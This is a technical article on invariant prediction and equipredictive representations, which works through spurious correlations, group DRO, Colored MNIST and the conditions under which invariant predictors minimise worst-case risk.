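# Invariant Predictors and Equipredictive Representations: Learning Relationships That Hold Across Environments

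## Environments, risk and correlations that change

Invariant prediction is a machine learning approach to building models that keep working on data from new sources. Such a model relies only on relationships between input and target that hold in every source, not on those that hold only in the sources of the training data. In the standard example, a classifier learns to recognize cows from ordinary photographs. Most of these show cows on grass, so the classifier can lower its error by using green ground as evidence for "cow", and it then fails on a cow at the beach. The pictures behind this example come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), in which a commercial image tagger labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on sand, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

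A few odd pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed in the wild and take a picture when an animal passes. Each camera therefore photographs the same background repeatedly. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. It misclassified 19% of the animal pictures at the old locations and 41% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, which suggests that the background was only part of the problem. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

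Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text, reached 84.77% accuracy on African camera-trap pictures after being adapted to them, but 16.17% on American ones. The species also differ between the continents, so the drop overstates the effect of the background. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 real questions in which a familiar association suggests the wrong answer, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene. All 15 vision-language models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, but scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. They drew the questions from GPT-4o's mistakes, so low scores are partly built in, above all for GPT-4o itself. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious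 Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still reports background-driven errors in models as recent as Qwen3.5-9B.

### Risk on average and risk in the worst case

An environment (some papers write "domain") is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution P_e(X, Y) of inputs X and targets Y. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) allow an environment to be a particular hospital, a time, a study, or some intersection of these. They number the environments but put no probability distribution over the numbers, so they don't have to assume that the next hospital is a random draw from a population of hospitals.

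The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_{(x,y)∼P_e} [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true target is y. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the examples from the set E of training environments and picks the f with the lowest average loss on the pool. With n_e examples from environment e and n in total, that average equals the sum over e of (n_e/n) times the average loss on e's examples. The less data an environment has, the less it affects the choice of f. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show that a model can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on some groups. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on new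 backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A standard network trained by ERM classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst combination of bird and background.

If the aim is a predictor that works everywhere, the natural quantity to minimise is the worst-case risk:

max over e in F of R_e(f)

F is the perturbation set, the set of environments over which the predictor is meant to work. It usually contains the training environments and many others from which the learner has no data. The choice of F is an assumption about the world. The chapter "Environment and Distribution Shift" in *Dive into Deep Learning* explains why such an assumption is needed, using a classifier for cats and dogs. If F contains, for every environment, another with the same pictures and all the labels swapped, a classifier with error r in one has error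 1 − r in the other. Its worst-case error is therefore at least one half, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss by that measure. If F contains only the training environments, the predictor doesn't have to be robust to any new environment.

Useful choices of F lie in between. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad F can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to distributions that will never occur. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) argues that data from several training environments help because they show which things vary. However, the data cannot establish how large the variation will be.

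### Covariate shift and concept shift

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, P_e(X, Y) = P_e(X) · P_e(Y|X), and either can change between environments. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. For example, a model trained on younger patients is used at a clinic with older ones, but patients of the same age with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill in both places. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the same picture might be labeled "soda" in one region and "pop" in another.

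Whether the cow at the beach is an example of covariate shift or concept shift depends on what X contains. If X is the whole picture, the animal's shape is visible, so a cow on sand is still a cow and only the frequency of such pictures has changed, which is covariate shift. If X is only the background, the probability of "cow" given X differs between a country of pastures and a country of beaches, which is concept shift. Much of the theory of invariant prediction relies on this dependence on X, because a learner can choose which functions of the picture to use.

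*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that concept shift, as usually defined, has no clear meaning where the inputs of two environments do not overlap. If nobody in one country photographs cows on beaches, the data from that country do not define P(Y|X) for such a picture, so it cannot be compared with P(Y|X) in another country.

Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift, and in healthcare, according to Butler and colleagues, joint shifts are more common than not. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a recent case. A network with cut-offs tuned on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health detected 42.4% of edema cases in that data but 0.8% in CheXpert, a collection from elsewhere. It still ranked the CheXpert patients well, giving a patient with edema a higher score than one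 without it more than 82% of the time. Those figures alone do not show which factor changed, and the remedy depends on it. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there are different. Calibrating the measurements helps in that case, whereas reweighting the training data to resemble the new patients does not.

### Interventions as a source of environments

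Causal models offer a disciplined way to write down a perturbation set. A structural equation model lists, for each variable, an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, with the noise terms independent and no loops among the variables. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a small one:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

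X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The arrow means assignment and runs one way, so raising X₁ raises Y, but setting X₂ by hand doesn't change Y. Running the equations from top to bottom produces data. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for instance with X₂ ← 0, and each intervention yields a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues let the perturbation set contain every environment that a valid intervention can produce. A valid intervention can change the equations for X₁ and X₂ in any way that creates no loop, but it must preserve the expected value of Y given its direct causes and keep the noise in Y's equation within a finite range. Moving a cow to the beach is valid because it changes only the background. The change in diagnostic criteria from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, one of the shifts that Butler and colleagues describe, is not valid because it changed the definition of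 Y.

### What shuffling throws away

Arjovsky and colleagues start from an informal definition, in which a correlation is spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. In the training data, spurious correlations look like any others, except that they vary from one source to the next. The standard practice of shuffling data erases this evidence. A slide by Bottou, in *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, reads "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST carefully shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers.

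When data from different environments are shuffled together, the pool no longer shows whether a correlation varied between them. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of cow pictures have a green background and one where 90% do. Suppose that camels stand on sand in the same proportions, and that both countries supply the same number of pictures, half of each animal. Then a green background means "cow" with probability 0.8 in one country, 0.9 in the other and 0.85 in the pool. Two countries at 0.85 each would give the same pool, and so would one at 0.7 and one at 1.0. A perfectly stable correlation and a very unstable one can therefore produce identical pooled data, and no algorithm that receives only the pool can tell them apart, however many pictures it gets. Recording which country each picture came from is enough to distinguish the cases.

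Environments can be types of media as well as places. Bottou gives the example of detecting whether a person in an image is making a phone call. In still photographs, a person near a phone is usually on a call, because that is the moment people choose to photograph. Films share this bias but also contain frames from just before and just after the call. The correlation between "near a phone" and "calling" is therefore positive in both sources but stronger in photographs, which suggests that it depends partly on how the images were collected.

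### Minimising the worst training risk

Once the environment labels are available, an obvious use for them is to minimise the largest training risk in place of the average. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues set it up with a perturbation set that contains every mixture of the training distributions, meaning every distribution of the form Σ λ_e P_e with weights λ_e that are non-negative and sum to one. Risk is an average over a distribution, so the risk on a mixture is the same mixture of the risks, and

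max over λ of Σ λ_e R_e(f) = max over e in E of R_e(f)

A predictor's highest risk over all mixtures of the training environments equals its highest risk in any single one, because a weighted average of risks cannot exceed the largest risk, and equals it when all the weight is on the worst environment. So a predictor whose highest risk in any training environment is 0.2 has risk at most 0.2 on every mixture of them.

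Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments. Any mixture of the two cow countries has between 80% and 90% of its cows on grass, so a country where the figure is 10% is not covered. Bottou gives the example of a search engine on successive days. If a query makes up 10% of the traffic on Monday and 12% on Tuesday, a steady trend gives 14% on Wednesday. Writing 14 as a weighted average of 10 and 12 requires weights of −1 and 2, but mixture weights cannot be negative, so the guarantee does not cover Wednesday. Group DRO also does not specifically select stable correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so it is in effect ERM with the environments in different proportions. If a spurious feature helps in all of them, reweighting will not remove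 it.

The protection the mixtures give depends on how the groups are defined. In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues made each combination of bird and background its own group, including waterbirds on land, which account for 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. In some mixtures of these groups, the usual correlation between bird and background disappears or reverses, so group DRO covers those shifts. But this requires someone to know in advance that the background is the problem and to label it in every training picture.

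### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a task to test methods that lack such labels, and it has since become the standard small benchmark for invariant prediction. They made it from MNIST's greyscale images of handwritten digits as follows.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label Y.
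3. Copy Y and flip the copy with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

| Environment | Digit shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training, colour flipped with probability 0.2 | 75% | 80% |
| Training, colour flipped with probability 0.1 | 75% | 90% |
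| Test, colour flipped with probability 0.9 | 75% | 10% |

The flipping in step 2 makes colour a better predictor of the label than shape in the training environments. Without it, shape would determine the label exactly, and a good classifier would have no use for colour. With some labels flipped, colour also carries information about Y that shape does not. Because that information changes from one environment to the next, P(Y|X) changes even when X is the entire image, so this is concept shift and not just a change in the mix of images. In causal terms, the label causes the colour, and the test environment is an intervention on the colour's equation.

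Group DRO also fails in the test environment. In any mixture of the training environments, colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time, so the odds that colour is right are at least 4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for shape. The rule with the fewest errors therefore follows colour wherever the two disagree. A classifier that uses only colour has a worst training error of 20%, compared with 25% for one that uses only shape, so minimising the worst training risk selects colour, just as ERM does. The colour rule is wrong on 90% of the test images.

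## What an equipredictive representation is

In Colored MNIST, a given shape is equally good evidence for a label in every environment, and a given colour is not. The concept of an equipredictive representation extends this distinction to any function of the input. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* defines it as a function Φ of X with the following property:

P_e(Y | Φ(X)) is the same for every environment e in F

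Φ can be X itself, a simple measurement such as the amount of green in a picture, or the output of a neural network's last hidden layer. The condition concerns only how Y depends on Φ, so a value of Φ can be common in one environment and rare in another. Suppose that Φ is the result of a blood test, and that one hospital sees far more positive results than another. Φ is still equipredictive if a patient with a given result is equally likely to be ill in either hospital.

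An invariant predictor is a model whose predictions follow P(Y|Φ) for some equipredictive Φ. It first uses Φ to turn the input into features, then uses a second function, which is the same in every environment, to turn the features into a prediction.

### Where the term comes from

The earliest formal definition that the risk extrapolation paper cites comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Maximal Invariant Predictor*. They consider the set of all features Φ for which

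Y ⊥ E | Φ

Here E is the environment, and the formula means that Y is independent of E given Φ, so once Φ is known, knowing the environment doesn't help predict Y. For example, if Y is the animal in a photograph and E is the person who took it, the animal's biological features belong to the set. The face alone might belong too, so the set can have many members.

Koyama and Yamaguchi called these features "invariant predictors". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduced the term "equipredictive representation" for two reasons. First, Φ is a representation rather than a predictor, since it makes no predictions until a classifier is added on top. Second, the new term is more consistent with the paper that introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses "invariant predictor" for the whole model, Φ and classifier together.

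The independence formula treats the environment as a random variable, which requires a probability distribution over environments, and often there is none. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) avoids this requirement by treating the environment as an index that the experimenter chooses. A set of features is then equipredictive if a single rule, which assigns a distribution of Y to each value of the features, is correct in every environment. This is the same condition as before, that P_e(Y|Φ) is the same in every environment.

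Other papers use other names for the same condition, including "sufficiency" and "invariant conditional". *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) calls it the standard premise of invariant prediction, but uses it only as motivation and proves its guarantees without it.

### The maximal version, and what "spurious" means

Many equipredictive representations are useless, so the definition needs a way to rank them. The usual measure is mutual information, I(Φ; Y), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning Φ. It is zero if Φ and Y are independent. For a label that is equally likely to take either of two values, it is at most 0.693 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. A maximal equipredictive representation is

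Φ* = the equipredictive Φ with the largest I(Φ; Y)

Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that, under certain conditions on the environments, predicting from Φ* gives the lowest possible worst-case risk. If Φ* is unique, the features it ignores are spurious. "Unique" has to mean unique up to a one-to-one relabelling of Φ*'s values, because such a relabelling preserves the information in Φ*.

By this definition, a feature is spurious relative to a perturbation set. If F contained only the two cow countries, and the share of cows on grass were the same in both, green ground would not be spurious. A feature that is not a cause can also be non-spurious. Koyama and Yamaguchi give the example of a chain, E → X → Y → Z, in which the environment E affects X, X causes Y, and Y causes Z. For instance, X could be exposure to a pollutant, Y a disease, and Z a blood marker that the disease raises in the same way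 everywhere. The marker is an effect of the disease, but it is not spurious, because P(Y|X, Z) is the same in every environment and X and Z together predict the disease better than X alone.

### Colored MNIST with two bits

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Colored MNIST to two bits of input, which makes it possible to check every representation by hand. All variables take the values 1 and −1:

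Y ← 1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each

X₁ ← Y, with its sign flipped with probability α

X₂ ← Y, with its sign flipped with probability β_e

X₁ stands for the shape of the digit and X₂ for its colour. Colored MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25 in every environment, with β_e = 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. In the real dataset the label is generated from the image, but the joint distribution is the same.

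Among images with X₁ = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.75 in all three environments, so shape is equipredictive. Colour is not equipredictive, because among images with X₂ = 1, the label is 1 with probability 1 − β_e, which is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three environments.

There are only four possible inputs, so all that matters about a representation is which of them it lumps together, and there are 15 ways to do that. Kamath and colleagues calculated the average of Y in every possible group of inputs. Only three representations have groups whose averages never depend on β_e:

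- the constant, which puts all four inputs in one group;
- X₁, the shape;
- the product X₁·X₂, which records whether shape and colour agree.

The product is equipredictive even though it depends on colour. Half of the images whose shape and colour agree have the label 1, and so do half of those whose shape and colour disagree, so the product doesn't help to predict the label. Shape carries 0.131 nats of information about the label and the other two carry none, so shape is the maximal equipredictive representation and colour is spurious.

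Colour is spurious even though it is the more informative feature in every environment. It carries 0.368 nats of information about the label when β_e is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.193 nats when β_e is 0.2. A learner that knew it was in the test environment could use colour very well by reversing the association between colour and label.

This reversal is only faintly visible in the training data. Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021), measured how much information the environment adds about the label once the colour is known. The figure is 0.010 nats between the two training environments and 0.283 nats between the training and test data, about 28 times as much. Both figures are zero when shape is used instead of colour.

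### What ordinary training learns, and what it costs

Kamath and colleagues measure loss as half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², so the best prediction for each input is the average of Y among examples with that input. ERM takes this average over the pooled training data. If the two training environments contribute equal amounts of data, the pool has the same distribution as a single environment with β = 0.15.

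When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1, either the label is 1 and neither bit flipped, which has relative weight 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, or the label is −1 and both flipped, which has weight 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The average label is therefore (0.6375 − 0.0375)/0.675 = 0.889. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, the weights are 0.1125 and 0.2125, so the average is −0.308. The averages for the other two inputs follow by symmetry. The invariant predictor uses only X₁, and the average label given X₁ = 1 is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

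| Input | ERM's prediction | Invariant prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = 1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

The sign of ERM's prediction always matches the colour, and shape affects only how confident the prediction is. The losses in the three environments are as follows.

| Environment | Loss of ERM | Loss of the invariant predictor |
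|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| Training, β = 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.375 |
| Test, β = 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.375 |

In the test environment, ERM does much worse than predicting 0 for every image, which would give a loss of 0.5. Most of ERM's loss comes from the 67.5% of test images on which the shape is right and the colour is wrong. Another large part comes from the 22.5% on which both are wrong, because ERM's predictions there are wrong with high confidence.

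The invariant predictor has a higher loss in both training environments, so minimizing the average training loss would not lead a learner to choose it. Even methods built to find it can miss it. Kamath and colleagues show that, with other flip rates, a simplified form of IRM relies on colour even more than ERM does.

### Edge cases

A constant Φ gives every input the same value, so P_e(Y|Φ) equals P_e(Y). It is equipredictive exactly when the overall label frequencies are the same in every environment. This is true in the two-bit model, where half of the labels are 1 in every environment, but not if 5% of patients are ill in one hospital and 20% in another.

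When the label frequencies vary, there may be no equipredictive representation. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) gives the example of hospitals with different diagnostic criteria. If the same patient counts as ill in one hospital and healthy in another, no function of the patient's data has a fixed relationship to the diagnosis. The paper therefore models how the relationship varies instead of looking for a part that stays fixed. Koyama and Yamaguchi, by contrast, assume that at least one equipredictive representation exists.

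Under pure covariate shift, P(Y|X) is fixed, so the whole input, Φ(x) = x, is equipredictive. It is also maximal, because no function of X can carry more information about Y than X itself. No informative feature is spurious in any useful sense, so a method that only enforces invariant relationships has nothing to remove. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives this as the reason not to expect IRM to improve on ERM under covariate shift.

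Even under covariate shift, a function of X may not be equipredictive. Suppose that at every clinic, a coughing patient is ill with probability 0.1 if young and 0.5 if old. Age and cough together are equipredictive, but cough alone is not, because the probability of illness given a cough then depends on the ages of the clinic's coughing patients. It is 0.18 at a clinic where 80% of them are young and 0.42 at a clinic where 20% are.

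Adding information can do the same. In the two-bit model, X₁ and X₁·X₂ are each equipredictive, but the pair is not, because together they reveal the colour. So a learner can't build the maximal representation by collecting every feature that is equipredictive on its own. It can't rely on compression either. Federici and colleagues point out that the information bottleneck, which penalises the total amount of information in Φ, uses no environment labels and may discard the stable part of the input.

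Each environment added to the perturbation set F adds an equality that Φ has to satisfy, so enlarging F can remove candidates but never add one. Suppose careless annotators label the images in a new environment, so that shape agrees with the label only 60% of the time. Shape no longer qualifies, and only the constant and the product remain, neither of which predicts anything. The label-swapping environments for cats and dogs have the same effect. If P(Y = 1|Φ) is p in one environment, it is 1 − p in the environment with the labels swapped, and the two are equal only at p = 0.5.

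A learner can compare P_e(Y|Φ) only across the environments it has data from, and equality there does not guarantee equality on F. If both training environments had β = 0.15, colour would appear invariant. In the two-bit model, any two different values of β are enough to show that it is not, because every average that depends on β differs between them. Kamath and colleagues show that this is a special feature of the model. They construct a family of environments that changes continuously with a number between 0 and 1, in which data from every environment below 1/4 are not enough to determine which predictors are invariant over the whole family. Even infinitely many training environments are not enough if the family can vary differently outside the range they cover.

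### Four conditions that go by the name of invariance

Papers on this subject use "invariant" for several easily confused conditions. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, sort the methods into families and note that their conditions often contradict each other. Two variations on the two-bit model show the differences. Federici and colleagues varied Colored MNIST in similar ways.

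In the first variation, the digits 5 to 9 make up 50% of the images in one environment and 80% in another, and shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time for either kind of digit. In the second, 50% of the images in one environment and 80% in another have the label 1, and each label still comes with the matching shape 75% of the time. The table shows which conditions colour and shape satisfy.

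| Condition | Colour, original model | Shape, original model | Shape, digit frequencies vary | Shape, label frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal P(Y\|Φ) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Equal E[Y\|Φ] | no | yes | yes | no |
| Equal P(Φ) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Equal P(Φ\|Y) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Equal risk, predicting 0.5 times the feature | no | yes | yes | yes |

IRM uses a slightly weaker condition than equipredictiveness. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a Φ such that one classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. Under squared error, the optimal classifier outputs the average of Y for each value of Φ, so a single classifier can be optimal everywhere only if E_e[Y|Φ = z] is the same in all environments where z occurs. Kamath and colleagues call a Φ with this property an "invariant representation", a phrase that more often means a representation whose own distribution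 is the same in every environment.

For a label with two values, the average determines the whole distribution, so the first two rows of the table are equivalent. For a numerical target they can differ. In the structural equation model of Arjovsky and colleagues, Y is X₁ plus noise, and the variance of the noise is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The average of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both environments, so X₁ meets the condition for IRM, but it is not equipredictive because the spread around that average differs. The weaker IRM condition is more useful here because the best prediction under squared error is the same in both environments.

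The definition compares only environments "where the value z occurs." If each camera trap has its own background and Φ records the background, no value of Φ occurs in two environments. With nothing to compare, Φ satisfies the definition without having any stable relationship to the animal.

**Equal distributions of the features.** Methods from domain adaptation, the study of moving a model from one environment to another, often make P(Φ) the same in every environment. Adversarial versions train a second network to guess the environment from Φ, and adjust Φ until that network can no longer do so. A representation with the same P(Φ) everywhere is usually called invariant, and this condition does not involve Y. In the two-bit model, each colour appears in half of the images in every environment, so colour meets the condition exactly.

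Matching P(Φ) can also do harm when the label frequencies change. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a label that is 1 in half of the examples in one environment and in 90% of those in another. If P(Φ) is the same in both, a classifier on top of Φ predicts 1 equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment therefore predicts 1 half of the time in the second, and gets at least 40% of the examples there wrong. (Arjovsky and colleagues put its accuracy at no more than 20%, but their numbers give a ceiling of 60%.) A classifier trained on the first environment without matching would have worked well in the second.

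**Equal distributions given the label.** One refinement is to match P(Φ|Y), the distribution of the features among examples with the same label, across environments. If P(Y) is also fixed, Bayes' rule then implies equal P(Y|Φ). Arjovsky and colleagues accept that this approach could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. The two conditions can give different results when frequencies change. In the first variation, P(Y = 1|X₁ = 1) stays at 0.75 but P(X₁ = 1|Y = 1) rises from 0.75 to 0.92, so matching P(Φ|Y) would rule out shape. In the second variation, P(X₁ = 1|Y = 1) stays at 0.75 but P(Y = 1|X₁ = 1) rises from 0.75 to 0.92, so equipredictiveness rules out shape.

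Wang and Veitch tie the choice between the two conditions to the causal structure of the problem, since neither is right in general. One of their examples is a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The disease causes the damage visible in the photographs, but lighting and worn cameras also affect them. The way the damage looks given the disease stays fixed, which favours matching P(Φ|Y). When the stable features are instead causes of the disease, P(Y|Φ) stays fixed, and an equipredictive representation is the right target.

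**Equal risk.** The last condition requires a predictor to have the same loss in every environment. This can hold without equipredictiveness, as in the second variation. The prediction 0.5·X₁ has a loss of 0.375 in both environments, because shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in each. It is still a poor prediction in the second environment, where even an image with X₁ = −1 has the label 1 with probability 0.57.

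Conversely, an equipredictive representation can have a different loss in each environment. In the model with noise variances of 10 and 20, the prediction X₁ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A predictor that uses X₁ alone could avoid that difference only by giving up accuracy in the quieter environment. Kamath and colleagues construct a case where the loss differs even without varying noise. It has two features, X₁ and X₂, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. For each feature taken alone, the average label is 0.3 times the feature in every environment, so both are equipredictive. But a value of 0 doesn't help predict the label, and the share of zeros in X₂ varies between environments. The loss of the best predictor based on X₂ therefore ranges from about 0.455 to 0.5, while that of X₁ stays at 0.47. Requiring the joint distribution of Φ and Y to be fixed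 would rule out X₂, but no representation can satisfy that requirement when P(Y) changes.

This example also complicates the definition of the maximal representation. X₂ carries more information about the label than X₁ in environments where X₂ is rarely 0, and less where it is often 0. No invariant predictor can use both features. Which one is "maximal" and which is spurious therefore depends on the environments used to calculate the mutual information.

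## When an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk

An invariant predictor relies on a relationship that holds in every environment but may be weak. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, predicting 0 for every image is invariant, and its loss is 0.5 everywhere. The loss of an invariant predictor can also vary between environments, and *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) points out that the hardest inputs determine its worst case, because a new environment can contain more of them. A classifier that misclassifies 2% of adult animals and 30% of cubs has an error rate of 30% in an environment with only cubs.

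Whether another predictor could do better depends on the perturbation set F. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites a result by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues for squared loss. If a set of features is equipredictive, predicting the average of Y given those features has the lowest worst-case loss over the family of all distributions with the same relationship between those features and Y. But each equipredictive set has its own family, so the result alone doesn't tell a learner which features to use. If F contains every distribution in which half of the labels are 1, the constant prediction 0 is optimal, because in some of those distributions the image is unrelated to the label. The shape predictor is optimal if F contains only the distributions in which shape has its usual relationship to the label.

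### The controllability condition

In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, a revised version of their paper, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) work out what F has to contain. For example, in the two-bit model, suppose that F includes an environment with β = 0.5, where colour is a coin toss. The best predictor there uses only shape and has a loss of 0.375, so no predictor can have a worst-case risk below 0.375. The invariant predictor has a loss of 0.375 in every environment, so it is optimal. The ERM predictor from the previous section already has a loss of 0.576 at β = 0.5, before the colours reverse.

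The general version is the controllability condition. An equipredictive Φ satisfies it if, for every environment e in F, there is a modified environment ẽ, also in F, with

P_ẽ(Φ) = P_e(Φ) and P_ẽ(Y|X) = P_ẽ(Y|Φ)

The first equation means that the modification does not change the distribution of Φ. The second means that in ẽ, the rest of the input gives no information about Y beyond what Φ gives. The second equation has to hold only in ẽ, so the rest of the input can be very informative in e.

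If Φ satisfies the condition, then f* = E[Y|Φ] has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, under squared error or cross-entropy. (For a class label, E[Y|Φ] is the list of class probabilities.) For any other predictor f and any environment e, the argument is a chain of three steps:

max over F of R(f) ≥ R_ẽ(f) ≥ R_ẽ(f*) = R_e(f*)

1. The worst-case risk of f is at least its risk in ẽ, because ẽ is in F.
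2. In ẽ, the best prediction from the whole input is the best prediction from Φ, so f cannot do better than f*.
3. Φ has the same distribution in e and ẽ, and Y depends on Φ in the same way in both, so f* has the same risk in both.

The chain holds for every e, including the one where f* has its highest risk, so the worst-case risk of f is at least that of f*.

Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate the condition with a dog photographed on grass. Let Φ be the appearance of the animal, and suppose that wind and lighting are the only parts of the environment that affect it. A photographer can recreate the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog looks the same, but the background now gives no information about the species. A modern studio can reproduce many kinds of wind and light, so each outdoor environment has a studio counterpart. The wind and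 light must match because, if studio animals were always well lit and easy to recognize, a low loss in the studio would be weak evidence of what is achievable outdoors.

Koyama and Yamaguchi call the condition necessary, but they prove only that it is sufficient. The three environments of Colored MNIST, with β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, are a counterexample to necessity. If F contains only these, colour is informative in all of them, so shape does not satisfy the condition. Shape is still optimal, because a predictor's average loss over β = 0.1 and β = 0.9 equals its loss at β = 0.5, which is at least 0.375. Its loss in one of those two environments must therefore be at least 0.375.

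### Perturbation sets that are too small or too large

If F contains only photographs of animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps to identify the animal, so a predictor that ignores it is no longer optimal. The same happens in the two-bit model if β ranges only from 0.1 to 0.4, because colour is then right more often than not in every environment. The best predictor for β = 0.4 uses both bits. Its loss is 0.364 there and lower for smaller β, so its worst-case loss is below the shape predictor's 0.375.

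At the other extreme, F might include total darkness, where every picture is black. Koyama and Yamaguchi note that the animal's appearance is then no longer equipredictive, and that the problem has no reasonable solution. Worst-case risk also stops being a useful guide, because no classifier can do better in the dark than guess from the frequencies of the species. If those frequencies are the same everywhere, a classifier that ignores the pictures has the same worst-case risk as one that recognizes every visible animal.

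### The maximal invariant predictor

The controllability condition is hard to check, because it concerns environments from which the learner may have no data. Koyama and Yamaguchi therefore prove a second theorem, which replaces the check with a quantity to maximise. It makes two assumptions:

- at least one equipredictive representation satisfies the controllability condition;
- every equipredictive representation is a function of a single one, Φ₀.

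Then Φ₀ has the largest mutual information with Y of all equipredictive representations, and E[Y|Φ₀] has the lowest worst-case risk. Let Φ be a representation that satisfies the controllability condition. Φ₀ contains everything in Φ and perhaps more. But in a modified environment, Φ captures all the information in the input about Y, so anything extra in Φ₀ doesn't help predict Y there. The two representations therefore give the same predictions in that environment, and because both are equipredictive, they give the same predictions in every environment.

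The second assumption is strong. Even the two-bit model violates it, because shape and the product X₁·X₂ are each equipredictive but are not jointly equipredictive. The conclusion still holds in that model only because the product contains no information about the label.

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion by assuming instead that Y equals a function of Φ plus noise independent of the whole input. Under this assumption, once Φ is known, the rest of the input doesn't help predict Y in any environment, whereas controllability requires this only in the modified environments. Colored MNIST does not satisfy the noise assumption, because colour helps predict the label even when the shape is known.

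### Two competing invariant features

Kamath and colleagues show what can go wrong without the second assumption, using the two three-valued features mentioned in the previous section. A number θ between −1/6 and 1/3 describes each environment. X₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and −1 or 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each. The average label given both features is

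E[Y|X₁, X₂] = 0.3(X₁ + X₂) + g_θ(X₁, X₂)

The correction g_θ averages to zero given either feature alone but changes with θ, so an invariant predictor can use one feature or the other, but not both:

| Predictor | Loss in environment θ |
|---|---|
| 0.3·X₁ | 0.47 |
| 0.3·X₂ | 0.47 + 0.09θ |

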